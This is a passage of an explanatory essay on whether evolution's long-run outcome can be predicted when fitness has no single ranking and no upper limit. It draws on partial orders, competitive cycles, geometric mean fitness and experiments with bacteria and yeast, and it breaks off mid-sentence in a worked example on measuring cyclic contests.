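# Can the Long-Run Outcome of Evolution Be Predicted When Fitness Has No Single Ranking and No Upper End?

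## The question and the terms it uses

Evolution by natural selection is a change in the make-up of a population of things that copy themselves. Some leave more copies than others, the copies resemble the originals, and over generations the population comes to consist mostly of the kinds that copied themselves best. Biologists can predict much of this change over short periods, especially in laboratory cultures of microbes. People have long disagreed about whether anyone could predict its long-run outcome.

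Most biologists meet the dispute as a thought experiment. In *Wonderful Life* (1989) the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined winding the "tape of life" back to the seas of the Burgess Shale, more than 500 million years ago, and letting it run again. He thought the chance that anything like human intelligence would turn up in the second run was "vanishingly small", in the passage that Bayesian Spectacles' *Replaying the Tape of Life* reprints. Simon Conway Morris, also a palaeontologist, drew the opposite conclusion from convergence, the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lineages. Evolution is "remarkably predictable", wrote Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable*, because life has few workable options. If the apes had not evolved large brains, he told Nautilus, dolphins or crows might have done so instead. (The evidence from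 real replays comes later, under "What repeats when evolution is run again".)

A more general argument leads to Gould's side. It has no single author. Its parts come from population genetics, from the mathematics of chaos, from the theory of what computers can and cannot work out, and from attempts to build evolving systems in software. Put together, they run as follows:

1. Variants have no overall ranking by fitness.
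2. New variants never run out.
3. So nobody can predict the long-run outcome of evolution.

The sections that follow test each step.

If every possible variant had a fixed place in one ranking, and the list of variants had an end, the best one would eventually appear, spread and stay, so the long-run outcome would be easy to predict. *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018), a paper on open-ended evolution in natural and artificial systems, describes a similar case, in which individuals that do not interact and that reproduce according to a fixed rule evolve towards a local optimum. This is a form better than its near neighbours, though perhaps not the best of all. Premise one removes the single ranking and premise two removes the end of the list, which seems to leave no basis for a prediction.

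The lack of a single fitness ranking and an upper end does not by itself make evolution's long-run outcome unpredictable. A counter that runs 1, 2, 3 and so on never ends or repeats, but its value at the thousandth step is easy to predict. A population that cycles forever through the same three forms has no best form, yet its future may be completely regular. Showing that the outcome is unpredictable takes further assumptions, and how much more must be assumed depends on what one is trying to predict.

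The closest published statement of the conclusion is by the philosopher of biology Charles Pence, who writes in *Randomness, Chaos, and the Predictability of Evolution* that the complexity and chaos of evolutionary change "may keep knowledge of the evolutionary future forever beyond our reach". His reasons are different, however. He argues that biologists can seldom collect enough data to estimate fitness well, and that some models of many traits at once are chaotic, so that two nearly identical starting points end far apart. His overall position is also milder than the quotation suggests, since he recommends "cautious agnosticism" and allows that forecasts from fitness can work in laboratory populations.

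### How a fitter variant takes over

The geneticist Richard Lewontin, quoted in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, reduced natural selection to three conditions: the members of a species differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals (inheritance), and different variants leave different numbers of offspring, either immediately or in later generations.

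Selection also requires that the difference between the variants cause the difference in their number of offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes two plant types that grow equally well in any given soil. By luck, more seeds of one type land on soil full of lead, and that type leaves fewer descendants. This result is due to chance rather than selection, since the two types would have done equally well in the same soil.

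Fitness is the rate at which a variant leaves copies or descendants, in a stated environment and over a stated period. The choice of period can change how two variants compare. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, describe an organism that gives birth at a rate of 0.2 per unit of time and dies at a rate of 0.1. It leaves 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 2 offspring in an average lifetime, and its lineage grows at a rate of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. A rival with a birth rate of 0.4 and a death rate of 0.2 also leaves 2 offspring per lifetime, but its lineage grows at a rate of 0.2. The two are equally fit when measured per lifetime, but the rival is fitter when measured per unit of time.

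With the environment and the period fixed, the arithmetic of a takeover is short. A variant's share of the next generation is its present share, multiplied by its own fitness and divided by the average fitness of the population. Let 99% of a population be type A, with fitness 1, and let 1% be type B, with fitness 1.1. The average is 1.001, so B's share in the next generation is 0.01 × 1.1 ÷ 1.001, or about 1.1%. That looks like nothing much. But the ratio of B to A grows by a tenth in every generation, and the gains compound:

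| Generation | Share of type B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 24 | 9% |
| 48 | 49% |
| 72 | 91% |
| 96 | 99% |

This S-shaped curve is about as good as evolutionary prediction gets. *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* (Chevin, 2010) explains that it holds when crowding does not change B's advantage and the two types do not affect each other's success. The curve also assumes that B is already well established, because a single new mutant can die before it reproduces, however large its advantage. J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1927, in a result that Smith and colleagues restate, that a mutant with a small advantage *s* escapes early extinction with a probability of about 2*s*. A mutant with a 10% advantage therefore has roughly one chance in five of escaping it.

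### Orders, gaps and circles

Giving each variant one fixed fitness number assumes a ranking. If variants A, B and C of an annual plant leave 3, 2 and 1 surviving seeds, then A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C. This ranking is a total order, which means that any two variants can be compared and the comparisons never run in a circle.

Now let the weather matter. Three other variants, P, Q and R, leave these numbers of surviving seeds:

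| Variant | Wet year | Dry year |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 2 |
| Q | 5 | 5 |
| R | 4 | 1 |

P and Q each beat R in both kinds of year, so R is dominated, meaning that at least one other variant beats it on every measure considered. P beats Q in one kind of year and Q beats P in the other, so neither ranks above the other. The result is a partial order, a ranking without cycles in which some pairs of variants cannot be compared.

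In a competitive cycle, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, as in rock, paper, scissors. Every pair has a clear winner, but no variant ranks at the top. A cycle gives no order at all, so it differs from a loose or incomplete ranking. Fixed fitness numbers could never produce a cycle, because if A's number is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, A's must also be higher than C's. A cycle arises only where a variant's success depends on which rivals it meets.

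People often use the phrase "fitness has no single ranking" for both partial orders and cycles, but the two have different consequences. In a partial order, a forecaster can still predict that R will lose. If newcomers replace only variants that they dominate, the population can never return to a form it has left, and with a finite list of variants the replacements must stop. The order doesn't determine whether they stop at P or at Q. In a cycle, the replacements never have to stop. A replaces B, C replaces A, and B replaces C, so three replacements, each by a fitter variant, return the population to where it began.

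More information can also close a gap in a partial order. For a lineage that lives through good and bad years, Smith and colleagues use the geometric mean of its growth, found by multiplying n yearly figures together and taking the nth root. If crowding is ignored and half the years are wet, P multiplies by about 4.5 a year and Q by 5, so Q wins. If three years in four are wet, P multiplies by about 6.7 and wins instead. P and Q can therefore be ranked once the frequency of wet years is known. More information of this kind would not resolve a cycle, because all the comparisons in a cycle are already known.

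Premise one denies only that there is an overall fitness ranking, one that would hold across all environments and against all rivals. Variants that share an environment can still be ranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues that explanations by natural selection need "consistent ordinal relations in fitness" among such variants, and that many field studies have found them.

### Variants that never run out

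Premise two is about the supply of novelty. In *Computability, Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem, and an inherent limit on the predictability of evolution* (2011), the theoretical biologist Troy Day distinguishes closed models of evolution from open-ended ones, using influenza as his example. A closed model tracks a short, fixed list of strains and a finite number of people who can catch them, so the system has a finite number of possible states. If each state determines the next, the system must eventually return to a state it has been in before, and from then on its history repeats. Someone with a perfect closed model could run it until the repetition began and would then have seen every state the system will ever reach.

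Real influenza has far more possible genotypes. The smallest of the virus's eight genome segments has about 800 letters, each of which can be any of four, so it has 4^800 possible sequences. Day estimates that this is about 10^400 times the number of atoms in the universe. Day argues that a closed model can do well over the short term but must fail once evolution produces a genotype the modeller did not list.

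Open-ended evolution is evolution that keeps producing new states and never settles or repeats. An endless supply of possible variants does not guarantee it. Some standard models in population genetics allow infinitely many gene variants, and yet their assumptions force the population into a stable statistical pattern. Nor is the supply endless in the strict sense, since the Earth holds only so many of the chemical building blocks that genes require. Day grants this and treats the number of possible populations as "effectively infinite". For forecasting that seems fair enough: a list that nobody could exhaust in the lifetime of the universe might as well have no end. (Formal definitions of open-endedness, and its varieties, belong to the section "Why adaptation may have no end point".)

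### Five things one might predict

The conclusion of the argument speaks of "the outcome", which can mean at least five things. One experiment illustrates them all. Since 1988 Richard Lenski and his colleagues have grown twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, identical at the start, in flasks of the same broth. One of the team, Zachary Blount, told the story in American Scientist's *Replaying Evolution* (2017), by which time the bacteria had passed 66,500 generations. A forecaster at the outset could have tried to predict:

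1. *The exact form that appears*, down to the mutations. Each of the twelve populations has its own collection.
2. *Whether a given form will ever appear*, at any date. After more than 33,000 generations, one population turned out to have evolved the ability to feed on citrate, an ingredient of the broth that *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. When Blount wrote, it was still the only one.
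3. *The class of traits that wins*. All twelve populations now consist of larger cells that grow faster on glucose.
4. *The statistical course*, such as the rate of fitness gain. Fitness rose quickly in every population and then more slowly, without ever stopping, and by generation 60,000 the twelve had reached similar levels.
5. *Bounds set by physical limits*. The food in a flask caps the number of cells that can live there.

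Success at one of these kinds of prediction is weak evidence of success at the others. *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence* notes that similar traits can evolve through different genetic mechanisms, so a forecaster may fail at the first kind and do well at the third. Waiting will eventually settle a question of the second kind if the answer is yes, but it can never establish that the answer is no. Day's example is whether a pandemic of the 1918 influenza strain will ever occur again.

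Bounds seem the safest of the five, but even they depend on knowing what to count. A limit on the bacteria's population size calculated only from glucose, their intended food, would have failed when some of them began eating citrate and clouded their flask. To hold, the limit had to include everything edible in the broth.

The third and fourth kinds of prediction are coarse-grained. They specify a class of outcomes or an average rather than the exact form. In Lewontin's terms, which Pence adopts, the forecaster sets "tolerance limits" and treats any two states within them as the same. Wider limits make prediction easier but less informative. The time span matters just as much. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* observes that a population that heads for a local optimum over a short period need not reach the highest peak over a longer one.

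The question also leaves open who is predicting. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, writing at Bayesian Spectacles, raises the strict determinist's objection that Gould's tape must play identically if rewound to an *identical* start. That may be true, but it wouldn't help a forecaster, who never knows the start exactly. Day asks the harder question of whether prediction would still have limits for someone who had a complete model and all the right numbers. He sets aside ignorance and bad luck, such as a volcanic eruption that reroutes air travel and the influenza with it.

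Gould and Conway Morris disagree about the third kind of prediction. Conway Morris gives up the first kind when he grants, as quoted in American Scientist, that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". Gould doubted that our own species would evolve again, and he also doubted that anything like human intelligence would, which is a class of trait. Neither denied that both chance and convergence occur. Tobler, Greenway and Kelley (2026) write in *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression of extremophile fishes* that the open question is whether biologists can predict when the repeatable part of evolution will prevail over the accidental part.

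## When variants cannot be ranked from worst to best

An obvious objection to the claim that fitness has no single ranking is that, in one population at one moment, every variant grows or shrinks at some rate. Ordering the variants by these rates gives a complete ranking for that moment, apart from ties, even if nobody has measured the rates.

Rankings fail only when a forecaster applies them to a different environment, a longer time span or a new set of rivals. Learning what the environment will be fixes the first problem, but the problem caused by changing rivals may remain however much the forecaster learns.

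Some apparent gaps in the ranking come only from how biologists measure fitness. They often grow a mutant in a flask with an ordinary strain, and *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2024) compares two common measures of the result. One is the mutant's lead at the end of a growth cycle, and the other is that lead divided by the number of generations the ordinary strain went through. Suppose the ordinary strain doubles 6 times in a flask with mutant M, which doubles 7 times. In another flask, mutant N wastes food, so the ordinary strain doubles only 4 times, while N doubles 4.8 times. M looks fitter per cycle, with a lead of 1 doubling against N's 0.8, but N looks fitter per generation, with a lead of 20% against M's 17%.

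When Fink and Manhart rescored Lenski's twelve bacterial populations, the two methods gave different rankings at almost every time point, although they agreed on the long-term trend. The methods always agree on whether a mutant beats the ordinary strain when the two share a flask. But they can rank two mutants, M and N, differently if the mutants never competed with each other. A direct contest between M and N would show which is fitter in that environment.

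### Two environments and a tipping point

A change of environment causes a more serious gap, like the one between the plants P and Q. The arithmetic that ranked them also gives an exact tipping point. Let three variants multiply by these factors each year:

| Variant | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.79 |

C is dominated because it loses ground to both A and B every year, so it loses under any mixture of the two environments. A forecaster can predict this without weather records, but the table alone does not show how long C's decline will take. If only A and C are present and every year is of the second kind, the ratio of C to A takes about 55 years to halve.

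For A and B, follow the ratio of A's numbers to B's. A year in environment 1 multiplies it by 1.3 ÷ 0.9, or 1.44. A year in environment 2 multiplies it by 0.8 ÷ 1.2, or 0.67. Let *p* be the fraction of years spent in environment 1. Over a long run, A gains on B if

1.44^*p* × 0.67^(1 − *p*) > 1.

Taking natural logarithms turns this into 0.368*p* > 0.405(1 − *p*), which holds when *p* is greater than 0.405 ÷ 0.773, or about 0.52. So A wins in the long run if environment 1 occurs in more than about 52% of years, and B wins if it occurs in fewer.

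This calculation compares geometric means. In the general rule given by Autzen and Okasha (2022) in *On geometric mean fitness*, a variant's growth factor in each environment is raised to the power of that environment's probability, and the results are multiplied. The variant with the highest product eventually dominates. Comparing ordinary averages can give the wrong winner. If the two environments are equally common, A and B both average 1.05 a year, which suggests a tie, but B wins because its geometric mean is 1.04 and A's is 1.02.

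Growth multiplies from year to year, so one terrible year can undo many good ones. In *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment*, Lewontin and Cohen (1969) showed that a population's expected size can grow without limit even as its probability of extinction approaches 1. Suppose that each year a population has a 90% chance of growing by 10% and a 10% chance of falling to 30% of its size. The arithmetic mean of its yearly growth factors is 1.02, so its expected size grows by 2% a year. But the geometric mean is about 0.97, so the population will almost certainly dwindle, and the expected size grows only because a few extremely lucky histories pull up the average.

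Smith and colleagues describe an annual plant that sets no seed in a drought. Germinating every seed is the best strategy in a constant climate, but in a variable one, the first drought wipes out a type that germinates all its seeds, and a type that leaves some dormant does better.

Autzen and Okasha point out that the rule assumes a large population and, in its standard form, growth that does not depend on crowding or on the mix of types. The rule also describes only the eventual outcome, which may take a long time to arrive. Suppose environment 1 occurs at random in 55% of years, so that A must eventually win. If A and B start with equal numbers, B still has about a 30% chance of being ahead after a century, and about a 5% chance after a thousand years. Autzen and Okasha cite a model by Russell Lande in which the better type is likely to spend a long period close to zero. In a real population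 of limited size, a type that rare can die out before its advantage shows.

The geometric mean is not the correct measure of fitness everywhere either, and Autzen and Okasha argue that no measure is. In the earlier comparison of offspring per lifetime with growth per unit of time, which measure correctly predicts the winner depends on whether crowding kills adults, kills the young or reduces births. Biologists can test whether a measure suits a given model, because the type that scores highest on it should be one that no rare mutant can displace. A forecaster who knows the conditions can usually find a suitable measure, so the lack of a universal one is a weaker obstacle than it sounds.

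The main difficulty for a forecaster is not knowing *p*. A forecaster who knows only that environment 1 will occur in 45% to 60% of years can confidently rule out C but can't choose between A and B. The order among A, B and C, like the order among P, Q and R, is more useful for predicting which variants will lose than which will win.

### Longer spans and changing rivals

Rankings can also flip over longer time spans, even in a constant environment. *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population* (Woods, Barrick and colleagues, 2011) compared four clones from a sample that Lenski's team had frozen at generation 500 of one of its populations. Two clones had mutations that later took over, and two came from lineages that later died out. The eventual winners were then 6.3% less fit than the eventual losers. Had that deficit lasted, the winners would have gone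 extinct in about 350 more generations.

To test whether luck had saved the eventual winners, the team founded ten new populations from each of the four clones and let them evolve for 883 generations. The winners' descendants finished about 2.1% fitter, on average, than the losers' descendants, so luck alone does not explain the outcome. The losers carried an early mutation in a gene called *topA* that helped at first but removed the benefit of later mutations in another gene, *spoT*. Mutations in *spoT* appeared in 6 of the 20 clones descended from winners and in none of the 20 descended from losers.

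Both rankings were correct, each for its own period. The philosophical paper *Evolvability* attributes such conflicts to two senses of fitness, which are how well an organism suits its present surroundings and how well its lineage does over a long time. Long-term fitness includes the capacity to evolve further. More information narrowed the gap between present and long-term fitness, but it came from running evolution forward forty times and gave only probabilities, since some descendants of the losers still beat some descendants of the winners.

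Variants may have no fixed ranking when their fitness depends on how common they are, even if every fitness value is known. Suppose variant Y always has a fitness of 1, while variant X has a fitness of 1.2 when it is very rare, falling steadily to 0.8 when it makes up the whole population. X is fitter than Y when it makes up less than half of the population and less fit when it makes up more than half, so no single ranking holds for all mixtures.

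Yet the outcome is easy to predict, because the population settles at half X and half Y. *Towards the Construction of a Mathematically Rigorous Framework for the Modelling of Evolutionary Fitness* makes the general point that traits can be enough to predict the long-term outcome if the modeller knows enough about the environment and how the organisms interact, which is a demanding condition.

Selection also may not move a population up a fixed scale of fitness, because a variant's fitness can change as its rivals change. *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* credits the geneticist Sewall Wright with recognising that selection can lower a population's average fitness when each variant's fitness depends on how common the variants are. For example, a tall plant might always leave more seeds than its short neighbours but shade every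 plant around it, including other tall ones. As the tall type spreads, the average number of seeds per plant may fall.

### How many variants stay in the running

If a partial order mainly identifies losers, its usefulness for forecasting depends on how many variants it rules out. That number falls quickly as more measures of fitness are added, such as growth in one environment, resistance to one poison or survival through one kind of winter.

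Suppose 1,000 variants each get an independent random score on every measure. With one measure, only the best variant is undominated. With two, the variants can be ordered by their score on measure 1, best first. No variant can dominate one ahead of it, because it scored lower on measure 1. So a variant is undominated exactly when it scores higher on measure 2 than every variant ahead of it.

The first variant in the line always passes this test. The second passes with probability 1/2, since either of the first two is equally likely to have the higher score on measure 2. The tenth passes with probability 1/10. The expected number of undominated variants is therefore

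1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000 ≈ 7.5.

This is also the expected number of record highs in a random sequence of 1,000 scores. *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (2009) generalizes this link, with each extra measure serving as the order of arrival.

With three measures, the variant in place *i* must be undominated on the other two measures among the first *i* in the line. By the result just derived, the chance of that is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*i*) ÷ *i*. Adding up these chances gives about 28.8. Jacobovic and Zuk (2021), in *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum among random vectors*, set out the formula that extends the calculation to any number of measures:

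| Independent measures | Expected undominated variants out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 28.8 |
| 4 | 76 |
| 7 | 401 |
| 10 | 765 |

So with ten measures, a forecaster who knows every score but not how to weigh the measures can rule out fewer than a quarter of the variants. Jacobovic and Zuk prove that in very large collections, almost every variant is dominated if the number of measures stays clearly below the natural logarithm of the number of variants, and almost none are dominated if it stays clearly above. For 1,000 variants, that logarithm is about 6.9.

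The calculation also shows how premise one combines with premise two, the endless supply of variants. With two independent measures, the expected number of undominated variants rises from 7.5 among a thousand to about 14 among a million and 21 among a billion. The undominated share shrinks towards zero, so nearly all newcomers can be ruled out, but the number of remaining candidates keeps growing without limit.

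That list is longer than the list of possible winners. Add to A, B and C a variant D, with yearly factors of 1.0 and 0.95. D does better than A in environment 2 and better than B in environment 1, so neither dominates it. But D never has the highest long-run growth, because at best it holds steady, while the better of A and B grows by at least 3% a year whatever the mixture of environments. This distinction is well known in research on problems with several goals. *Analyzing the Effect of Objective Correlation on the Efficient Set of MNK-Landscapes* (2012) separately identifies the undominated solutions that are "supported", meaning that they come first under some fixed weighting of the goals.

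A more important reply is that real measures are seldom independent. When variants that do well on one measure tend to do well on the others, the best all-rounders dominate most other variants, but the undominated set grows when doing well on one measure tends to mean doing badly on another. *Pareto Local Optima of Multiobjective NK-Landscapes with Correlated Objectives* (2012) gives an idea of the size of the effect. It used artificial landscapes of 262,144 possible "genotypes", each scored on two measures, and counted the genotypes that no near neighbour dominated. The average count was 82,093 when the measures had a strong negative correlation (−0.9) and 672 when they had an equally strong positive one.

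Both cases occur in nature. *Natural genetic variation in Arabidopsis thaliana defense metabolism genes modulates field fitness* reports field trials of the small plant *Arabidopsis thaliana* in which no genotype outperformed all the others in all three environments. One genotype had the highest fitness in one trial and the lowest in another, and a second showed the opposite pattern. In yeasts, however, the biologist Chris Todd Hittinger and his team found no evidence that species able to live on many foods do worse on each of them than specialists do, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Hittinger had expected such a trade-off. How far a partial order narrows the possible outcomes therefore has to be measured case by case.

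Similarly, which organism has "won" evolution so far depends on the measure. *Pelagibacter communis*, a minimal ocean bacterium with roughly 10^28 living cells, may have the most individuals. Plants, and trees in particular, have the most biomass. Humans come first only on a measure such as the energy an organism controls, if that includes power stations and burning fuel as well as food. None of these leaders dominates the others, because each leads on a different measure.

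A forecast that some kind of organism will "come to dominate" has to specify the measure of dominance in advance, because it can be true by one measure and false by another. This holds even though natural selection has no endpoint, trees and ocean bacteria hardly compete with each other, and whether a variant spreads depends on its number of surviving descendants, not its biomass or control.

### A contest among 300 yeasts

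*An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates*, a 2025 preprint by Khristich, Ghosh and colleagues, is the most direct test so far of how well an early ranking predicts the later result. The team mixed more than 300 natural strains of baker's yeast, each carrying a DNA barcode, and grew the mixture in six media, with 20 replicates in each. Every two days they moved a small sample to fresh medium. The longest runs lasted 91 transfers, or about 720 generations. The team measured each strain's initial fitness by counting barcodes over the first five transfers, roughly 40 generations.

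A strain's initial fitness varied greatly from one medium to another, with almost no correlation between some media, so an overall ranking of the strains would have been of little use. Within each medium, however, initial fitness predicted very well which strains would last. Khristich and colleagues called a strain a finalist if it made up at least 1% of any replicate at the last available reading. In the four media they followed long term, every finalist came from the top 5% by initial fitness, and no medium had more than five finalists. Three strains picked at random from 300 would all fall in the top 15 about once in 10,000 tries.

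In the other two media, a single strain took over all 20 replicates within five transfers. The team stopped those runs at 184 generations, when the same strains were still dominant.

Predicting which of the leading strains would win was harder. In one of the four long-running media, the same single strain dominated at the end of all 20 replicates. In another, some replicates ended with one dominant strain and others with two. A third seemed to settle into a lasting mixture of three strains, though only 10 of its replicates survived to the end. The fourth produced a mix of these outcomes. Its leading strains followed similar courses for the first 200 to 300 generations and then diverged, apparently as new mutations arose. In one replicate, a strain that had fallen below one cell in a thousand seems to have gained a strongly beneficial mutation and quickly become common again.

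This result probably differs from that of Woods and colleagues, whose eventual winners started from behind, because the early disadvantages differed in size. With a deficit of 6.3%, those bacteria had several hundred generations to catch up, but most of the wild yeasts did not. Khristich and colleagues acknowledge that strains outside the leading group died out within the first few transfers and had almost no chance to show whether they could adapt further. The experiment is good evidence that a large early disadvantage is usually fatal, but much weaker evidence about small ones.

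It also leaves out some of the interactions most likely to disrupt a ranking. Before the competition began, the team removed strains that carry a killer virus, because they secrete a toxin that poisons other yeasts. How well such a strain does depends on which other strains are in its flask.

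## When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Toxins like the one that killer yeasts secrete can create a competitive cycle. Some strains of *E. coli* make colicins, proteins that kill related bacteria. *The Network HHD* (Strang, Abbott and Thomas, 2020), a paper on the mathematics of tournaments, describes a laboratory experiment with three strains. One made a colicin, one was sensitive to it, and one resisted it but made none. In paired contests, the producer beat the sensitive strain by poisoning it. The sensitive strain beat the resistant strain because resistance slows growth. The resistant strain beat the producer because the toxin did not harm it and it reproduced faster.

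Another example is the side-blotched lizard. Large males with orange throats hold large territories and usually defeat medium-sized males with blue throats, who defeat small males with yellow throats. The yellow-throated males resemble females and hold no territory, but they beat the orange-throated males by sneaking into their territories.

How a population in such a cycle changes over time depends on how much a type gains from a win compared with how much it loses from a defeat.

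### Three courses for one game

Biologists usually study such contests with the replicator equation. In this equation, a type's share of the population grows in proportion to the difference between its own fitness and the average. Let *x*, *y* and *z* be the shares of rock, paper and scissors. Each type gains *a* for a win, loses *b* for a defeat and gets nothing against its own kind. Rock's fitness is then *az* − *by*, and its share changes at the rate

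d*x*/d*t* = *x*[(*az* − *by*) − *m*],

where *m* is the average fitness, (*a* − *b*)(*xy* + *yz* + *zx*). Paper and scissors have matching equations.

The three types are in balance when each makes up a third of the population. To see whether a population moves towards that balance, follow the product *xyz*. It is largest when the shares are equal and falls to zero when any type disappears. Adding up the three equations gives its proportional growth rate:

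(*a* − *b*)[1 − 3(*xy* + *yz* + *zx*)].

The part in square brackets is zero at the balance point and positive everywhere else, so the outcome depends on whether *a* is larger than *b*.

If *a* is greater than *b*, the product rises and the population spirals in towards equal shares. A forecaster can predict this outcome without knowing the starting shares, as long as all three types are present.

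If *a* equals *b*, the product never changes and the population repeats the same circuit forever. Starting from 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, each type's share swings between about 18% and 52%, and averages exactly one third over a full circuit. The range and average are therefore easy to predict. The date of a distant peak is harder to predict, because each disturbance moves the population to a new circuit with slightly different timing, and nothing pulls it back.

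If *a* is less than *b*, the product falls, and each swing brings the population closer to losing a type. Scissors shrink at rate *b* while rock dominates, but recover only at rate *a* once paper takes over. If *b* is twice *a*, each period of dominance therefore lasts about twice as long as the one before. With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2 per generation, 100 generations of rock dominance reduce scissors to about two individuals in a billion, and the following 200 generations of paper dominance reduce rock to about four in a billion billion.

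In the equation, no share ever reaches zero, but a real population of a billion would have lost rock by then. Scissors would then beat paper and take over for good. A forecaster can predict the order in which the types become most common and that only one will survive. Which one survives depends on the starting mixture and on chance when numbers are very low.

*Effect of Parity in Cyclically Competing Communities* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a model with four populations. It follows the rare populations through one full turn of the cycle. The cycle is stable if they end up rarer than they started.

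All three courses are orderly. With only three types, the replicator equation cannot produce chaos, which the next section covers.

### Toxic bacteria in mixed and unmixed places

The equation assumes that every individual is equally likely to meet every other. Bacteria on a surface mostly meet their neighbours, and this changes the outcome of the colicin cycle. The review *Spatial structure* explains that in a well-mixed culture a rare producer gains little, because other strains share the benefit of its killing while it alone loses fitness by making the toxin. On an agar plate or in a biofilm, the toxin stays concentrated near the producer, which kills the sensitive cells around it and takes over their space. Patches then continually pass from one strain to another, and no strain takes over the whole habitat.

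In a well-mixed flask, the same three strains could easily be reduced to one. If producers are common enough to wipe out the sensitive strain, only producers and resistant cells remain, and the resistant cells win. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing how well the strains are mixed, as well as which strain wins each pairwise contest. *Systems biology of lactic acid bacteria* mentions a later experiment that found the same cycle outside laboratory dishes, in mice that shared a cage and each carried one of the three strains.

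Researchers have also built such a cycle on purpose. *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions* reports an experiment with three *E. coli* strains, each of which makes a different toxin, called a colicin. One colicin disrupts protein production, one breaks down DNA and one damages the cell membrane. Each strain is immune to its own colicin and to that of the strain it is meant to beat, so the red strain kills the green, the green kills the blue, and the blue kills the red.

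The replicator equation shows one reason why the weakest type in a cycle might do well. Suppose the winner of each contest gains what the loser loses, but the stakes between rock and scissors are half those in the other two contests. The balance point then moves from equal thirds to 40% rock, 20% paper and 40% scissors. Rock becomes more common when its attack weakens because the scissors it spares keep down paper, which beats rock. Ranking the types by strength of attack would therefore give a wrong prediction of which are most common.

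Computer simulations of cycles in space are also only partly predictable. In *Monitoring biodiversity on highly reactive rock-paper-scissors models* (2025), every highly competitive version of the game still had all its species after 6,000 generations. When the rules treated the species alike, their average numbers were equal and none dominated for long, but under unequal rules one species stayed ahead of the others. The average numbers were much easier to predict than which species would occupy a given spot.

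### A descendant that loses to its ancestor

The bacteria and lizards in these cycles live at the same time. Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020), in *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, report a cycle along a single line of descent, in which each new type beats the one it replaces but the last type loses to the first. Such a cycle is a greater challenge to the idea of evolutionary progress.

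The team had earlier evolved about 600 populations of baker's yeast for 1,000 generations, freezing samples at intervals. To their surprise, a cell line from the end of one population's run lost to the ancestor in direct competition. They then thawed clones from generations 0, 335 and 1,000 and competed them in pairs for 50 generations, starting each pair at several ratios.

The generation-335 clone was 3.8% fitter than the ancestor, and the generation-1,000 clone was 1.2% fitter than the generation-335 clone. But the generation-1,000 clone often lost to the ancestor, although adding the two advantages would give it an edge of about 5%. It could win only if it began above a certain share of the population.

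The cause was a virus that yeast cells pass from mother to daughter. It carries the instructions for a toxin and for immunity to that toxin. The ancestor made the toxin and was immune to it. The generation-335 clone had lost the ability to kill but was still immune. By generation 1,000 the immunity had gone too. Losing it did no harm in a population where no cell made the toxin any more, but it was a serious weakness against the thawed ancestor. The more ancestors in the mixture, the more toxin it contained.

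To test this explanation, the team removed the virus from the ancestor and repeated the contest. Without the toxin hiding its improvements, the generation-1,000 clone was 4.3% fitter than the ancestor whatever the starting mixture, close to the 5% expected from adding the gains from the two steps.

Losing the toxin benefited the virus itself, not the yeast. When the team put the generation-335 virus into virus-free ancestral cells, their fitness did not differ significantly from that of cells given the original virus. In cells carrying both the original and a mutant virus, the mutant usually took over, even though the team passed each line through a single cell seven times to limit competition between cells. All the lines lost the ability to kill. Selection among yeast cells and among the viruses inside them had together produced a yeast that grew better but was easier to poison.

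The team demonstrated the full cycle in only one lineage, but the changes behind it were common. Of 142 populations with the same ancestor and growing conditions, about half had lost some or all of their killing ability by generation 1,000, and about 10% had lost both killing and immunity.

Buskirk and colleagues say that theirs is the only known case of such a cycle along a line of descent. They doubt an older, widely cited claim by Paquin and Adams, who reported four successive takeovers in 245 generations of yeast. Even the strongest known beneficial mutation would have needed at least 150 generations to take over that yeast population once. Buskirk and colleagues think Paquin and Adams compared rivals that lived at the same time rather than ancestors and descendants.

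*Failure to progress* (Greig and Ono, 2021), a commentary on the experiment, describes the result as evolution going round in circles. That description fits the contests between thawed clones better than what happened in the flask, where the population never returned to its starting point. Returning would have required a killer to reappear, and none of the 142 populations regained lost killing ability or immunity. The experiment shows that a series of improvements need not add up to an improvement over the ancestor, but it gives no reason to expect evolution to return to old forms.

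Even without a cycle, competitors can be impossible to rank if the winner depends on their starting numbers. *Inhibitory interactions promote frequent bistability among competing bacteria* describes contests among 18 strains of *Streptomyces*, a soil bacterium. The team ran each pairing twice, with each strain once as the common resident and once as the rare invader. In many pairs, neither strain could invade the other. Neither strain in such a pair is fitter in general, but anyone who knows which one is already common can predict the winner.

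### Measuring how cyclic a contest is

Sets of variants differ greatly in how cyclic they are, so labelling each one simply "ranked" or "cyclic" leaves out information. Strang and colleagues use a method that splits any set of pairwise results into two parts, one that fixed scores for the competitors would produce and one that consists of cycles favouring no competitor overall.

The yeast clones make a convenient example. In place of the odds of winning, which Strang and colleagues use, take each clone's percentage lead in growth. The ancestor's lead over the last clone varied with the mixture, so assume one in which it was 1%. Going round the circle, the leads are 3.8, 1.2 and 1.0, which add up to 6.0. Fixed fitness numbers would make that sum zero, because every clone's number would be added once and subtracted once. The cyclic part is therefore 6.0 ÷ 3 = 2.0 in each contest, and the ranking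 part is what remains:

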